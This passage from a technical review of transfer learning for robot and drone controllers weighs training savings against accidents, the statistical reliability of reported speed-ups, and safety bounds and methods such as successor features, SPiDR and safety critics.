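With one target task, transfer takes 1,750,000 steps in total, against 1,000,000 from scratch. With two, both approaches take 2,000,000. Transfer needs fewer steps from the third task onwards. With three tasks, it takes 2,250,000 steps against 3,000,000, a speed-up of only 1.33, compared with fourfold for the target task alone.

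Failed transfers delay the break-even point. If one target task in three gains nothing from the old controller, the average saving falls to 500,000 steps, and it takes three target tasks to recover the steps used to train the source controller. Steps used to choose a source controller or tune the fine-tuning method also count against the saving.

### Fewer training steps and fewer accidents

A shorter training run usually causes fewer accidents. If both runs average 4 accidents per 10,000 steps, training from scratch causes

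$$1{,}000{,}000\times\frac{4}{10{,}000}=400$$

accidents and training with transfer causes 100. The transferred controller is exactly as dangerous per step as the untrained one, and the whole reduction comes from stopping earlier. If it averaged 16 accidents per 10,000 steps instead, it would cause 400 accidents in a quarter of the time. The source training may also have caused accidents. At the same rate, its 1,500,000 steps add 600, unless they took place in a simulator.

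These totals don't measure the safety of the finished controller, because they count only accidents during training. Suppose the controller trained from scratch had 400 accidents in training and the transferred one had 100. After training, the first could still have 1 accident per 100,000 steps and the transferred one 5. The transferred controller would then cause 4 extra accidents per 100,000 steps in operation. After 7.5 million steps, or about 104 hours at 20 decisions a second, these extra accidents would equal the 300 it avoided in training.

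*Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023) therefore measures safety with curves of its own. If $C_{\text{T}}(0)$ and $C_0(0)$ are the average safety costs per episode at the start, with transfer and from scratch, and $d$ is the permitted limit, its "safety jump-start" amounts to

$$\max\big(C_0(0),d\big)-\max\big(C_{\text{T}}(0),d\big)$$

If the cost limit is 10 and an untrained controller starts at a cost of 60, a transferred controller that starts at 25 has a safety jump-start of 35. One that starts at 4 has a safety jump-start of 50, because any cost below the limit is counted as 10. The difference in time to safety compares how many steps each controller needs before its cost meets the limit. Both measures cover safety during training, so target-task safety needs a separate test of the finished controller, with learning and exploration switched off.

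### Weak baselines and few training runs

A speed-up can also come from a badly trained baseline. Researchers often tune the settings of their own method, such as the learning rate, more carefully than those of the controller trained from scratch. A large study by Toyota Research Institute, *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues, 2025), found that choices such as how to rescale the data often affect performance more than changes to the architecture or algorithm. In a fair comparison, researchers try the same number of settings for both methods.

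The number of steps to the threshold also varies between training runs, because the initial weights and the order of the data depend on the random seed, the number that initializes the random number generator. Suppose the standard deviation between runs is 30% of the average. The 95% confidence interval is then the average plus or minus about 75% with three runs, and plus or minus 21% with ten. Three runs per method would often be too few to establish even a twofold speed-up.

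Choosing the best run makes the comparison less reliable. Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) note in *RAPTOR*, a study of quadrotor control, that researchers commonly train with many seeds and pick the best final controller. If the transferred controller is the best of ten runs and the baseline comes from a single run, part of the difference between them is due to luck.

Testing a trained controller also adds uncertainty. Barreiros and colleagues calculate that with 50 trials, the confidence interval for a success rate is generally 20 to 30 percentage points wide. They warn that many robotics papers may be measuring noise.

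### Robot arms and hands

Barreiros and colleagues ran the most careful of the recent comparisons. They pretrained one network on about 1,700 hours of robot demonstrations, then fine-tuned a copy for each task. The baseline was the same type of network, trained from scratch on only that task's demonstrations. The scorers did not know which controller was running, the trial order was random, and a camera overlay helped them put the objects in the same starting positions each time. The study included 1,800 trials on real robots, 50 for each combination of task, controller and test condition, and more than 47,000 trials in simulation.

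The fine-tuned controllers did better overall on five new real-world tasks, including slicing an apple and installing a bicycle brake rotor. The difference in success rate was statistically significant on two of the five tasks. The difference in the share of intermediate steps completed, a more sensitive measure, was significant on four. When setting a breakfast table, a controller fine-tuned on 15% of the demonstrations completed more steps than one trained from scratch on all of them. Overall, Barreiros and colleagues estimate that pretraining cuts the demonstrations needed for a given performance by a factor of three to five.

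The advantage was smaller on simulated tasks that the pretraining data already covered. Under normal conditions, the fine-tuned controller was significantly better on 3 of 16 tasks. When the researchers changed the lighting, textures and camera positions, it was better on 10 of 16. It was also significantly worse on one task in each condition. In one of these tasks, turning a cup upside down, the robot never left its starting position in 89 of 200 trials. The statistical tests limit false findings to 5% for each task, not across all tasks together, so an isolated exception could be chance. However, the robot's failure to move in 89 trials suggests a real fault in that controller.

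Another training run might not have had that fault. The probability of success depends on the weights $w$ that training happens to produce:

$$P(\text{success}\mid\text{data})=\int P(\text{success}\mid w)\;p(w\mid\text{data})\;dw$$

The trials estimate $P(\text{success}\mid w)$, the probability that a controller with particular trained weights $w$ succeeds. The intervals that Barreiros and colleagues report don't account for how weights vary between training runs, which they say would be very expensive to measure. Their results are therefore stronger evidence about which of the tested controllers was better than about which method is better.

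Pretraining used 48,000 updates on batches of 2,560 examples, or about 123 million examples. For each real task, fine-tuning used 9.6 million examples and training from scratch used 32 million, a saving of 22.4 million. After six tasks, the total saving exceeds the number of examples used in pretraining. This is a rough estimate based on training lengths the researchers set in advance, not on measured time to threshold.

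It takes many more new tasks to make up for the demonstrations collected for pretraining. According to the trial data the team released in 2026, the breakfast task had 229 demonstrations, so using only 15% of them saves about 195. The institute's own part of the pretraining data contains 64,262 demonstrations, so it would take about 330 new tasks to save as many at that rate. The comparison is crude, because demonstrations differ in length and the fine-tuned controller outperformed the baseline rather than matching it.

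Smaller studies also find the largest benefits when data from the target task are scarce. In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026), a robot arm had to move a chess king. One controller started from a released robot model, and the other from the same model after further training on 10,000 simulated demonstrations. After fine-tuning on 128 real demonstrations, the simulation-trained controller succeeded in 18 of 25 trials and the other in 2. The 95% confidence intervals are about 51–88% and 1–26%, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. In other pairs of controllers, the simulation-trained one succeeded 14 to 17 times and the other 5 to 10 times, and a gap as small as 14 against 10 could easily be chance. Since the released model was already pretrained, the experiment measures the value of the extra simulated training, not the saving over an untrained network.

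*Pre-training Visual Dexterity in Simulation* (2026) compares pretrained controllers with a baseline trained from scratch. On five real tasks, with one to two hours of demonstrations each, the pretrained controllers made more progress on average in every task. The researchers ran 20 trials per controller, which gives a confidence interval about 46 percentage points wide at 50% success. The pretrained controllers' advantage on all five tasks is therefore stronger evidence than the size of any one difference. *Hi3R-VLA* (2026) reports 54.3% success with pretraining and five demonstrations per task, compared with 50.8% without pretraining and ten demonstrations per task. Its gains were smaller when the test conditions closely resembled the training data.

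The benefit of pretraining can disappear with enough data from the target task. In *HEX* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, pretraining sped up learning on a single task but hardly changed the final result when test conditions matched training. The evidence is mainly training losses, which measure how closely the network reproduces the demonstrations and only indirectly indicate success on the robot.

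Pretraining can also hurt performance. *Learning Robot Behavior Priors from Non-Robotic Synthetic Data* (2026) describes a model pretrained on artificial data and fine-tuned on increasing amounts of robot data. It outperformed a model trained from scratch when there was little robot data, but on some datasets the model trained from scratch overtook it after only 1,000 to 5,000 examples. The researchers call these findings preliminary and suspect that the two phases conflict, because pretraining uses each artificial dataset once, while fine-tuning repeats one dataset many times.

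*Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) found a similar reversal with a critic pretrained on 64 tasks. On new scenes and new objects, robots using this critic started with a much higher success rate than robots using an untrained one. The gap closed within one round of training, and the pretrained critic then fell behind in both settings. The experiment used three random seeds. One possible explanation is loss of plasticity, in which a network trained for a long time becomes worse at learning new things, but the researchers did not test it. A short trial would have favoured the pretrained critic, so a trial meant to detect negative transfer should continue after the gap closes.

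### Drones and legged robots

Drone controllers usually train by reinforcement learning in simulation, so researchers can directly count the steps saved. *Efficient Knowledge Transfer for Jump-Starting Control Policy Learning of Multirotors* (Rehberg, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) describes a library of controllers for different drone designs. For a new design with four or six rotors, the researchers run the stored controllers on it and start training from a suitable one. They report saving "on average up to 73.5%" of the interactions with the simulator, compared with training from scratch. That is a speed-up of about 3.8 times, though "up to" makes it an upper figure rather than a typical one.

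Building the library also takes training time. If each of ten stored controllers took as long to train as a new one does from scratch, it would take 14 further designs to recover that time, even with the full 73.5% saving on each. A company that had already built those ten drones would have the controllers already, so it could leave their training time out of the calculation.

Eschmann and colleagues go further and skip training on the target drone. They trained 1,000 teacher controllers, each for a different simulated quadrotor, and distilled them into one small network, which they flew on ten real quadrotors weighing from 32 g to 2.4 kg. Training each teacher took 31 minutes on one processor core, and training all of them took about 34 hours on a laptop. Distillation took another 1.9 hours. Since training a dedicated controller also takes about 31 minutes, the shared network saves computing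 time only if it is used on slightly more than 1,000 different drones.

Computing time is a poor measure of the shared controller's benefit. A dedicated controller needs an accurate model of its drone, and someone has to measure the drone again whenever its hardware changes. The shared controller avoids that work. It also performed well with far fewer teachers in some simulated tests, so a version that needs less training may be enough.

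The shared controller loses some precision. On a fast figure-eight course, its average tracking error on a small drone called the Crazyflie was 0.19 m, against 0.17 m for a controller trained specifically for that drone. Horizontal error alone was 0.19 m and 0.15 m, respectively. The dedicated controller's result comes from earlier work, not a side-by-side trial. The shared controller flew five consecutive loops, which shows that its flight is repeatable but not how much the error would vary if the researchers trained the network again. The average error also doesn't show the largest deviation, which determines whether a drone hits a nearby wall.

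For legged robots, *Pretraining in Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Locomotion* (2025) reports a smaller benefit. The researchers let each robot explore without a task, trained a network to infer which action had led from one state to the next, and used that network's weights to initialize both the actor and the critic. Across nine simulated environments and three robots, this improved sample efficiency by 36.2% and task performance by 4.3% on average, compared with starting from random weights. A 36.2% improvement in efficiency can mean either 36.2% fewer steps or 36.2% more progress per step (about 27% fewer steps). Reporting step counts avoids this ambiguity.

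Training savings measured in simulation still need to be tested on hardware. *H-Zero* (2025) pretrained a controller on several humanoid robots, then tried it on real robots it had not trained for. These robots moved jerkily, drifted, and became unstable at high speeds. A few rounds of fine-tuning made their walking steadier. The hardware assessment was qualitative, so there are no fall rates to compare.

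### Driving

Driving studies report collisions more often, but many lack a baseline trained from scratch. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) moved a simulated driving controller from Boston to Singapore, where it failed in 57.7% of episodes without further training. After further training in Singapore, it failed in an average of 7.7% of episodes over five runs, and the share of episodes that failed with a collision fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. Adaptation therefore made the finished controller safer in Singapore, but these results do not show whether it was faster than training from scratch or how many collisions happened during training.

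*CORAL* (2026) has a similar gap. Its controller, trained in one simulated town, reached its goal in at least 68% of episodes in each of seven unfamiliar towns, but the researchers never ran their baselines outside the training town.

In *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026), researchers added a collision-risk signal to an existing driving system, either by fine-tuning it for 5 epochs (passes through the training data) or by training it from scratch for 30. They averaged the results over three runs in a simulated town. The fine-tuned system had a higher overall driving score (5.07 against 4.88) and a better score for traffic violations in general (0.217 against 0.199). The system trained from scratch had the lowest collision rate of all the versions tested, 1.58 per kilometre, and completed more of its routes.

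The researchers recommend fine-tuning because it requires much less training, preserves overall driving performance and still handles every type of violation effectively. With three runs, the small difference in overall score could be due to chance. An engineer who must limit collisions would have reason to choose the longer training, but could not see why from a report that gave only the overall score and the sixfold reduction in epochs.

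## Using old controllers on a new task without further training

With zero-shot transfer, the only open question is whether the unchanged controller is safe on the new task, which depends mostly on whether the dynamics have changed. If only the objective is new, the engineer can re-score the stored controllers' expected behavior against the new objective. If the dynamics are new, the engineer needs either a bound on the loss of safety or a controller trained with a margin for error.

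### Successor features for a new objective

Successor features separate what a controller will do from how much the engineer values it. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features*, extend the technique to tasks with a safety limit. Without the limit, it works as follows:

1. The engineer chooses a list of features $\phi$, quantities the system can measure at every step, so that each task's reward is a weighted sum $r=\phi^{\top}w$. The tasks then differ only in their weights $w$.
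2. For each stored controller $\pi_i$, training estimates the discounted total of every feature that will follow if the system takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then obeys $\pi_i$:

$$\psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_i}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\phi_t\;\Big|\;s_0=s,\;a_0=a\Big]$$

3. For a new task with weights $w_{\text{new}}$, the value of the action is the product $\psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)^{\top}w_{\text{new}}$.
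4. In each state, the system takes the action with the highest value under any stored controller.

Suppose a delivery drone has two stored controllers. Controller A learned to deliver as many parcels as possible, and controller B learned to save battery. In the drone's present position, their expected totals are:

| Stored controller | First action | Parcels delivered | Battery units used | Steps above people |
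|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | North | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| A | South | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| B | North | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| B | South | 6 | 2 | 0 |

If each parcel adds 1 point and each battery unit used subtracts 1, the four rows are worth 6, 2, 5 and 4 points, so the drone flies north. If each battery unit subtracts 3 points instead, the rows are worth −2, −8, −1 and 0, and the drone flies south. The drone repeats the comparison at every step, so it can follow A for a while and then B. If the estimates are exact, the combined controller does at least as well on the new objective as every stored controller.

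The transfer is zero-shot only if the engineer knows the new task's weights in advance. Otherwise the system must learn them from the rewards it receives. New dynamics, such as a strong headwind, would also make every battery figure in the table too low.

### Adding a safety limit to successor features

So far, the drone has chosen its action without using the last column of the table. Feng and colleagues treat safety cost as another weighted sum of the features, so the drone can predict it from the same stored totals. It then picks the action with the highest value of predicted reward minus $\lambda$ times predicted cost, where $\lambda\ge 0$ sets how much each unit of cost counts against the reward. If each unit of battery use lowers the reward by 1 and $\lambda=1$, the four rows score 2, 1, 2 and 4, and the drone flies south.

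The right multiplier depends on the new task, and training a controller there to find it would defeat the purpose. Feng and colleagues instead estimate it from the stored controllers. Starting from $\lambda=0$, their algorithm picks the stored controller with the best combined value, compares its expected cost $C_i$ with the limit $d$, and adjusts the multiplier by a step size $\eta$:

$$\lambda\;\leftarrow\;\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(C_i-d)\big)$$

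(They state safety as a score that must stay above a threshold, which amounts to the same thing. Their printed update contains the reward value where the derivation needs the safety value, so an engineer who copies it should correct it.)

Suppose the limit is 2 steps above people, and A would choose north and B south. At $\lambda=0$, A scores higher, 6 to 4, but its 4 steps above people exceed the limit, so $\lambda$ rises. Once $\lambda$ passes 0.5, B scores higher and spends no steps above people, so $\lambda$ falls, and it settles at 0.5. The search works only if some random mix of the stored controllers meets the limit. If A and B both spent at least 3 steps above people, no mix would meet the limit, and $\lambda$ would grow indefinitely.

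Their main theorem bounds how much combined value the transferred controller $\pi$ loses compared with the best one for the new task:

$$Q^{*}-Q^{\pi}\le\min_i\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\phi_{\max}\|w-w_i\|+\phi_{\max}\|\lambda^{*}v-\lambda_i^{*}v_i\|+|\lambda^{*}-\hat\lambda|+\epsilon(1+\hat\lambda)\Big)+2\tau|\lambda^{*}-\lambda_i^{*}|$$

Symbols with the index $i$ refer to a stored task, and those without it refer to the new one. The weights $w$ define the reward, the weights $v$ define the safety score, and $\tau$ is the required total safety score. The ideal multiplier is $\lambda^{*}$, its estimate is $\hat\lambda$, $\epsilon$ is the largest error in the stored value estimates, and $\phi_{\max}$ is the largest size of the feature vector. The loss is therefore small if at least one stored task resembles the new one in both reward and safety, and if the estimates are accurate. The factor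 in front, which is 40 when $\gamma=0.95$, makes the bound loose. At $\hat\lambda=1$, errors of 0.05 in the value estimates then add 4 points to the bound, twice the reward of 2 for reaching the goal in one of the paper's test environments.

A controller can also lose little combined value and still exceed the limit. At $\lambda=0.5$, A and B both have the same combined value as the best mix. But if the drone chooses A and keeps following it, it spends 4 steps above people, twice the limit.

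Feng and colleagues tested the method in three simulated environments: a grid of four rooms with traps, a two-link arm and a small mobile robot. The grid experiment had 128 tasks in sequence, with 20,000 steps each. Averaged over ten runs, the method generally had the fewest safety failures among the transfer methods, and its reward rose from task to task. Two methods that trained from scratch did much worse with the same number of steps per task. One of them needed about 350,000 steps on the arm, where the limit was 100,000 per task.

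The multiplier seems to account for most of the safety benefit. Estimating it led to fewer failures than fixing it at 0 or 1. A version that kept the estimated multiplier but didn't choose among stored controllers had a similar number of failures but earned less reward.

The system kept learning on every new task and took some actions at random, so these runs were not fully zero-shot. When the researchers turned off random exploration halfway through the grid tasks, failures almost stopped. This result is encouraging for zero-shot use, though it comes from a grid world. The method also requires a fixed list of possible actions, so a drone with continuously adjustable thrust would have to round its commands to a few levels.

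### A safety bound for a simplified model

In *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025) object that these guarantees assume the safety-related dynamics stay the same, while in most applications some change is inevitable. Engineers often introduce such a change deliberately by training a controller on a simplified model and then running it on the full machine. In *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026) bound the loss of safety this can cause.

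Their main example is a quadrotor, which must tilt before it can accelerate sideways. Its position and velocity form the outer state $S_t$, and its tilt and rotation rates form the inner state $X_t$. The tilt affects the position, but the position doesn't affect the tilt, which makes this a cascade system. In the simplified model, the neural controller chooses a tilt $X_t^{\star}$ and the drone adopts it instantly. On the full drone, a conventional low-level controller turns the drone towards $X_t^{\star}$, so the real tilt lags behind. The average gap is the tracking error $e_t=\mathbb{E}\|X_t-X_t^{\star}\|$, and Rabiei and colleagues assume that it obeys

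$$e_t\le\alpha\,e_{t-1}+\beta\,\mathbb{E}\|X_t^{\star}-X_{t-1}^{\star}\|$$

The probability that the full drone stays in the safe set for the whole flight is then at least

$$1-\delta-\frac{L\,(e_0+\beta D)}{1-\alpha}$$

where

- $\delta$ is the limit on the expected number of unsafe steps in the simplified model
- $e_0$ is the tracking error at the start of the flight
- $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, bounds the share of the error left after one step
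- $\beta$ is the new error that each unit of change in the command adds
- $D$ bounds the total expected change in the command over the flight
- $L$ is the sensitivity of the outer motion to tilt errors

The first step of the proof compares the two models over a single time step. They differ only because the real tilt isn't the commanded one. The total variation distance between two models is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. By the definition of $L$, this distance is at most $L e_t$ for the next outer state. Applying the tracking inequality repeatedly gives

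$$L e_t\le L\Big(\alpha^{t}e_0+\beta\sum_{\ell=1}^{t}\alpha^{t-\ell}d_\ell\Big)$$

where $d_\ell$ bounds the expected change in the command at step $\ell$.

The second step adds these differences over the flight. The distance between the two models' distributions over whole trajectories is at most the sum of the one-step distances. An error that enters at one step shrinks by a factor of $\alpha$ at each later step, so its total contribution is at most $1+\alpha+\alpha^2+\dots=1/(1-\alpha)$ times its initial size, and the sum is at most $L(e_0+\beta D)/(1-\alpha)$. In the simplified model, the limit on unsafe steps keeps the probability of leaving the safe set at or below $\delta$. A completely safe flight is one event, so its probability can fall by no more than the distance between the two trajectory distributions.

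With $\delta=0.025$, $L=0.1$, $e_0=0$, $\beta=0.2$ and $D=0.5$, the drone is safe with probability at least

$$1-0.025-\frac{0.1\times0.2\times0.5}{1-0.8}=0.925$$

at $\alpha=0.8$. At $\alpha=0.99$, the last term is 1 and the bound is below zero, so it guarantees nothing. If a step lasts 0.05 s, a low-level controller with $\alpha=0.8$ halves its error in about 0.15 s, and one with $\alpha=0.99$ takes about 3.4 s. Stricter training can't make up for slow tracking. Even with $\delta=0$, the guarantee at $\alpha=0.8$ is only 95%.

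The guarantee also weakens on longer flights. Flight length doesn't appear in the formula, but $D$ grows with every change of command. If the commanded tilt changes by 0.01 radians per step, $D$ reaches 0.5 after 2.5 s and the guarantee is 92.5%. The guarantee falls to 87.5% after 5 s and to zero after about 49 s.

The sensitivity $L$ may be the weakest link. At hover, one radian of tilt error changes the sideways speed by about $9.81\times0.05\approx0.49$ m/s per step. If gusts add random speed changes with a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s per step, then

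$$L\approx\frac{0.49}{0.05\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx3.9\ \text{per radian}$$

and the bound is empty even at $\alpha=0.8$. Getting $L$ down to 0.1 would take random speed changes of about 2 m/s in every step. Less noise makes $L$ larger, because the two models' predictions then overlap less. With no noise at all, different tilts always lead to different next states and no finite $L$ exists. Rabiei and colleagues describe their assumption about $L$ as mild and say that it holds for their quadrotor, but the equations they give for the simulation contain no random disturbance.

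### The quadrotor test

Rabiei and colleagues tested the prediction that better tracking means safer transfer. They trained a controller on the simplified model to fly a simulated 1 kg quadrotor to a target exactly on the edge of the safe set, so any overshoot counted as a violation. They then ran it on the full model with different settings of the low-level controller, testing each from 100 starting conditions. The natural frequency, from 2 to 12 rad/s, determines how fast the drone turns to the commanded tilt, and the damping ratio, from 0.2 to 1.0, determines how far it swings past that tilt.

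Flights failed only when the natural frequency was 5 rad/s or lower and the damping ratio was 0.6 or lower. The average tilt error was also highest in this range. All 100 flights in each of the other settings were safe, though the true failure rate in any one setting could still be as high as about 3% (95% confidence). The test supports the predicted trend, but it doesn't check the formula, because Rabiei and colleagues didn't measure $L$, $\alpha$, $\beta$ or $D$.

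Training also did not enforce the theorem's starting condition. It limited the discounted average cost per step to 0.025, whereas the theorem limits the total cost per flight. If we ignore the discount, every 200-step flight could include 5 unsafe steps and still meet the training limit.

The result is still useful to an engineer who changes a payload. If a wide payload doubles the drone's rotational inertia and nobody retunes the low-level controller, the controller's natural frequency and damping ratio both fall by a factor of $\sqrt2$, for example from 6 rad/s and 0.7 to about 4.2 rad/s and 0.5. Failures occurred in that range. The theorem doesn't cover the separate problem of the payload's weight, because the proof assumes that a drone at the commanded tilt moves exactly as in the simplified model, and a heavier drone doesn't.

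### Randomised simulation

When engineers don't know exactly how the dynamics will change, they often use domain randomisation, which means training one controller in many simulators with different masses, frictions or motor strengths. A controller that works in all of them is more likely to work on the real system, but ordinary randomisation limits only the average cost. If the limit is 10, and a car's cost is 0 in the dry half of the simulators and 18 in the wet half, the average is 9 and the controller passes, even though its cost on wet roads is 80% over the limit.

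Training in simulators that all resemble reality can also produce an unsafe controller, as *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) shows with a small example. A controller makes one choice, which leads either to a state with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 per step forever, or to a state with neither. Action 1 leads to the first state with probability 0.6 in every simulator and 0.7 in reality. For action 2, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.6. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a cost limit of 5.4, training selects action 1, because it earns more reward and its simulated cost, $9\times0.6=5.4$, just meets the limit. Its real cost is 6.3, which exceeds the limit, while action 2 would have been safe with a real cost of 5.4.

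Widening the range of simulators doesn't always help. In a simulated race car task, As and colleagues varied a throttle parameter between 0.4 and 0.6, then over wider ranges, the widest being 0.1 to 0.9. The controller broke the safety limit every time.

### SPiDR and the price of caution

SPiDR adds a penalty to the safety cost wherever the simulators disagree. The argument starts from a bound on the real cost:

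$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi)\le\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[C_{\xi}(\pi)\big]+\frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\big[D_W(\hat p_{\xi},p^{\star})(s,a)\big]$$

$C_\xi$ is the cost in a simulator with parameters $\xi$, and $L_C$ measures how strongly future cost depends on the present state. The Wasserstein distance $D_W$ measures how far the simulated next states are from the real ones, averaged over the states and actions the controller meets in simulation. If the right-hand side stays within the limit, so does the real cost. Nobody can compute $D_W$ without real data, so SPiDR substitutes a quantity that is available in simulation:

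1. At each training step, $n$ simulators with different parameters predict the next state from the same state and action.
2. The algorithm adds up the variances of their predictions over all components of the state, which gives $v(s,a)$.
3. It replaces the cost $c$ with $c+\kappa v$, where the constant $\kappa$ sets the degree of caution.
4. A standard algorithm for constrained problems trains the controller with the new cost.

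If four simulators predict a car's next speed as 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 m/s, the variance is 0.005. With $\kappa=45$, a value the researchers used on their race car, this variance adds 0.225 to the cost. If the predictions are 1.6, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.4 m/s, the variance is 0.08 and adds 3.6. The controller therefore learns to avoid manoeuvres whose outcome is hard to predict, whereas a uniformly stricter limit would make it cautious everywhere.

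As and colleagues prove that a controller trained this way meets the expected-cost limit on the real system if the penalty is at least as large as the real mismatch term. That condition can fail because simulators can agree and still all be wrong. If they all omit the same tyre effect, $v$ stays small where the error is large. The paper's bound on the mismatch includes a separate term for the distance between reality and the average simulator, which adding more simulators doesn't reduce. The theorem also limits only the average cost, so occasional episodes can still exceed the limit.

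In practice, SPiDR coped with at least one omission of this kind. The researchers trained a simulated race car on a simple model that left out tyre forces and detailed motor behaviour, then tested it on a model that included both. Of the four methods they compared, only SPiDR met the limit.

The SPiDR paper also tested simulation-trained controllers on two real machines, with five trials per controller on a remote-controlled race car and ten on the four-legged Unitree Go1. The Go1's safety cost was the number of steps in which any joint went beyond 75% of its limit. On both machines, controllers trained with ordinary randomisation met the cost limit in simulation but clearly exceeded it in reality. Training the car's controller with a stricter limit, even zero, did not bring its real cost within the original limit. Controllers trained with SPiDR met the limit in both simulation and reality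 on both machines. With only two tasks and a few trials per controller, these results are better evidence that SPiDR can work on hardware than of how often it fails.

Performance suffered little on these machines. SPiDR's more cautious car scored higher than the one with ordinary randomisation, which tended to overshoot its target. On the Go1, the two methods lost a similar amount of reward between simulation and reality, and the SPiDR controllers completed every trial without a fall. The theorem doesn't limit how much performance can suffer, though. The penalty can keep a robot away from places that are safe but hard to simulate, and in a simulated pole-balancing task, the value of $\kappa$ that met the limit under every tested motor strength lost some reward. SPiDR needs little extra computing. Eight simulators per step were enough in three simulated tasks, and training a camera-based controller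 took 33 minutes instead of 30.

Choosing $\kappa$ is harder. As and colleagues recommend starting on the real robot with a large value and lowering it until the measured cost approaches the limit. The first run may be zero-shot, but the final, less cautious controller depends on tests on the robot, any of which could exceed the limit. An engineer who can't risk such tests has to keep the cautious version.

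### Training with disturbed actions

Zubia and colleagues build a margin with a single simulator by disturbing the controller's actions during training. At a noise weight of 0.29, for example, the robot executes a mixture of 71% of the controller's action and 29% random noise. A heavier or more slippery robot also responds differently from what the controller intended, so practice with disturbed actions may prepare the controller for new dynamics. The researchers also tried an adversary that chooses disturbances to maximize the safety penalty, and a bonus for varied actions. Because their controllers train without a task, standing still would be the easiest way to be safe, so the researchers reward them for moving.

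The accompanying theorem assumes that both tasks have the same actions, that the new task's states map onto the old ones without losing safety information, and that the possible new dynamics are bounded. If the old cost limit is also at least as strict as the new one, then for some distance $\rho$, any controller that is safe under all dynamics within $\rho$ of the old ones is also safe on the new task. This nearly restates the goal. The theorem doesn't establish how much noise produces a given $\rho$, or whether any controller is safe over such a wide range.

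The experiments were in simulation only. A small robot had to avoid one hazard in the first task, five in the second, and eight hazards plus eight movable vases in the third. After training, the researchers ran each controller unchanged under 64 combinations of mass and friction, each between half and one and a half times its original value. The table shows the highest expected cost over the 64 combinations for some of the controllers trained with random noise:

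| Noise weight | Task 1 (limit 5) | Task 2 (limit 8) | Task 3 (limit 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 805.1 | 862.6 | 536.9 |
| 0.12 | 873.5 | 842.8 | 89.7 |
| 0.23 | 2.3 | 91.3 | 286.2 |
| 0.29 | 3.2 | 95.7 | 859.0 |

With a noise weight of 0.29, the controller stayed within the limit everywhere in the first task and became much safer in the second, though not safe enough. In the third task, it was worse than a controller trained without noise. Its average cost also rose, from 89.3 to 168.2, so the result doesn't come from one unlucky combination. The adversary's results were just as uneven. The table shows that some controllers tolerate new dynamics far better than others, but Zubia and colleagues warn that each figure comes from a single batch of controllers, so we can't tell from it which noise weight is best.

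Most of the noise-trained controllers earned about as much reward under the original dynamics as the one trained without noise. Engineers therefore can't identify a fragile controller from its reward under those dynamics, and have to test each candidate under varied dynamics.

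## Limiting accidents while the controller trains on the new task

If the unchanged controller is too unsafe or too slow, it has to keep learning on the target task, possibly in part on a real machine. Neither constrained algorithms nor a teacher that only speeds up learning, as in Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning, offers much protection during this training. To limit accidents, the engineer needs to transfer either some knowledge of what is dangerous or a controller that can take over in time to prevent them.

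### Limiting the damage of each violation

An early approach accepts that violations will happen and limits the harm they do. Held, McCarthy and colleagues (2017), in *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer*, consider a robot arm that learned its task in simulation and continues learning in the real world. The arm starts with weak torques, and the torque limit $T_{\text{lim}}$ rises as the measured violation rate $p_u$ falls. They assume that damage occurs only during a violation and that the worst possible damage is proportional to the torque limit. In suitable units, expected damage is then at most $p_u T_{\text{lim}}$, and the requirement becomes

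$$p_u\,T_{\text{lim}}\le D_{\text{safe}}$$

where $D_{\text{safe}}$ is the damage the engineer will tolerate on average. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with a torque limit below $D_{\text{safe}}$, so that the requirement holds even if the arm violates its safety rule all the time.
2. Run the controller, measure $p_u$ and update the weights.
3. Estimate how much $p_u$ could rise because of the new torque limit ($\Delta p_1$) and because of the new weights ($\Delta p_2$).
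4. Set $T_{\text{lim}}=D_{\text{safe}}/(p_u+\Delta p_1+\Delta p_2)$ and repeat from step 2.

For $\Delta p_1$, Held and colleagues use the probability that the controller commands a torque at or beyond the current limit, and they count every such command as unsafe. If $D_{\text{safe}}=2$, the violation rate is 0.2 and the two allowances together add another 0.2, the torque limit is 5. If the rate and the combined allowances each fall to 0.05, the limit rises to 20.

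The arm reportedly improved without exceeding the expected-damage limit during learning. However, the calculation relies on a measured violation rate, and after 20 trials without a violation, the true rate could still be 14%. With allowances of 0.05, the algorithm would then set the torque limit to 40, and expected damage could reach $0.14\times40=5.6$, almost three times the permitted amount.

The method also requires that weaker actions do less damage. This is reasonable for an arm that bumps into a cup, and Held and colleagues suggest that a speed limit could serve the same purpose for other machines. A drone doesn't meet this requirement, because it falls if its thrust limit is below its weight.

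### Vetoing actions that are likely to fail

A single violation rate can't distinguish a dangerous action from a harmless one. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, therefore train a second network, a safety critic, to estimate the risk of each action. It learns in a setting where failures are tolerable, such as a simulator, and then moves to the new task together with the controller. The estimate satisfies

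$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a)=I(s)+\big(1-I(s)\big)\,\gamma_{\text{safe}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a')\big]$$

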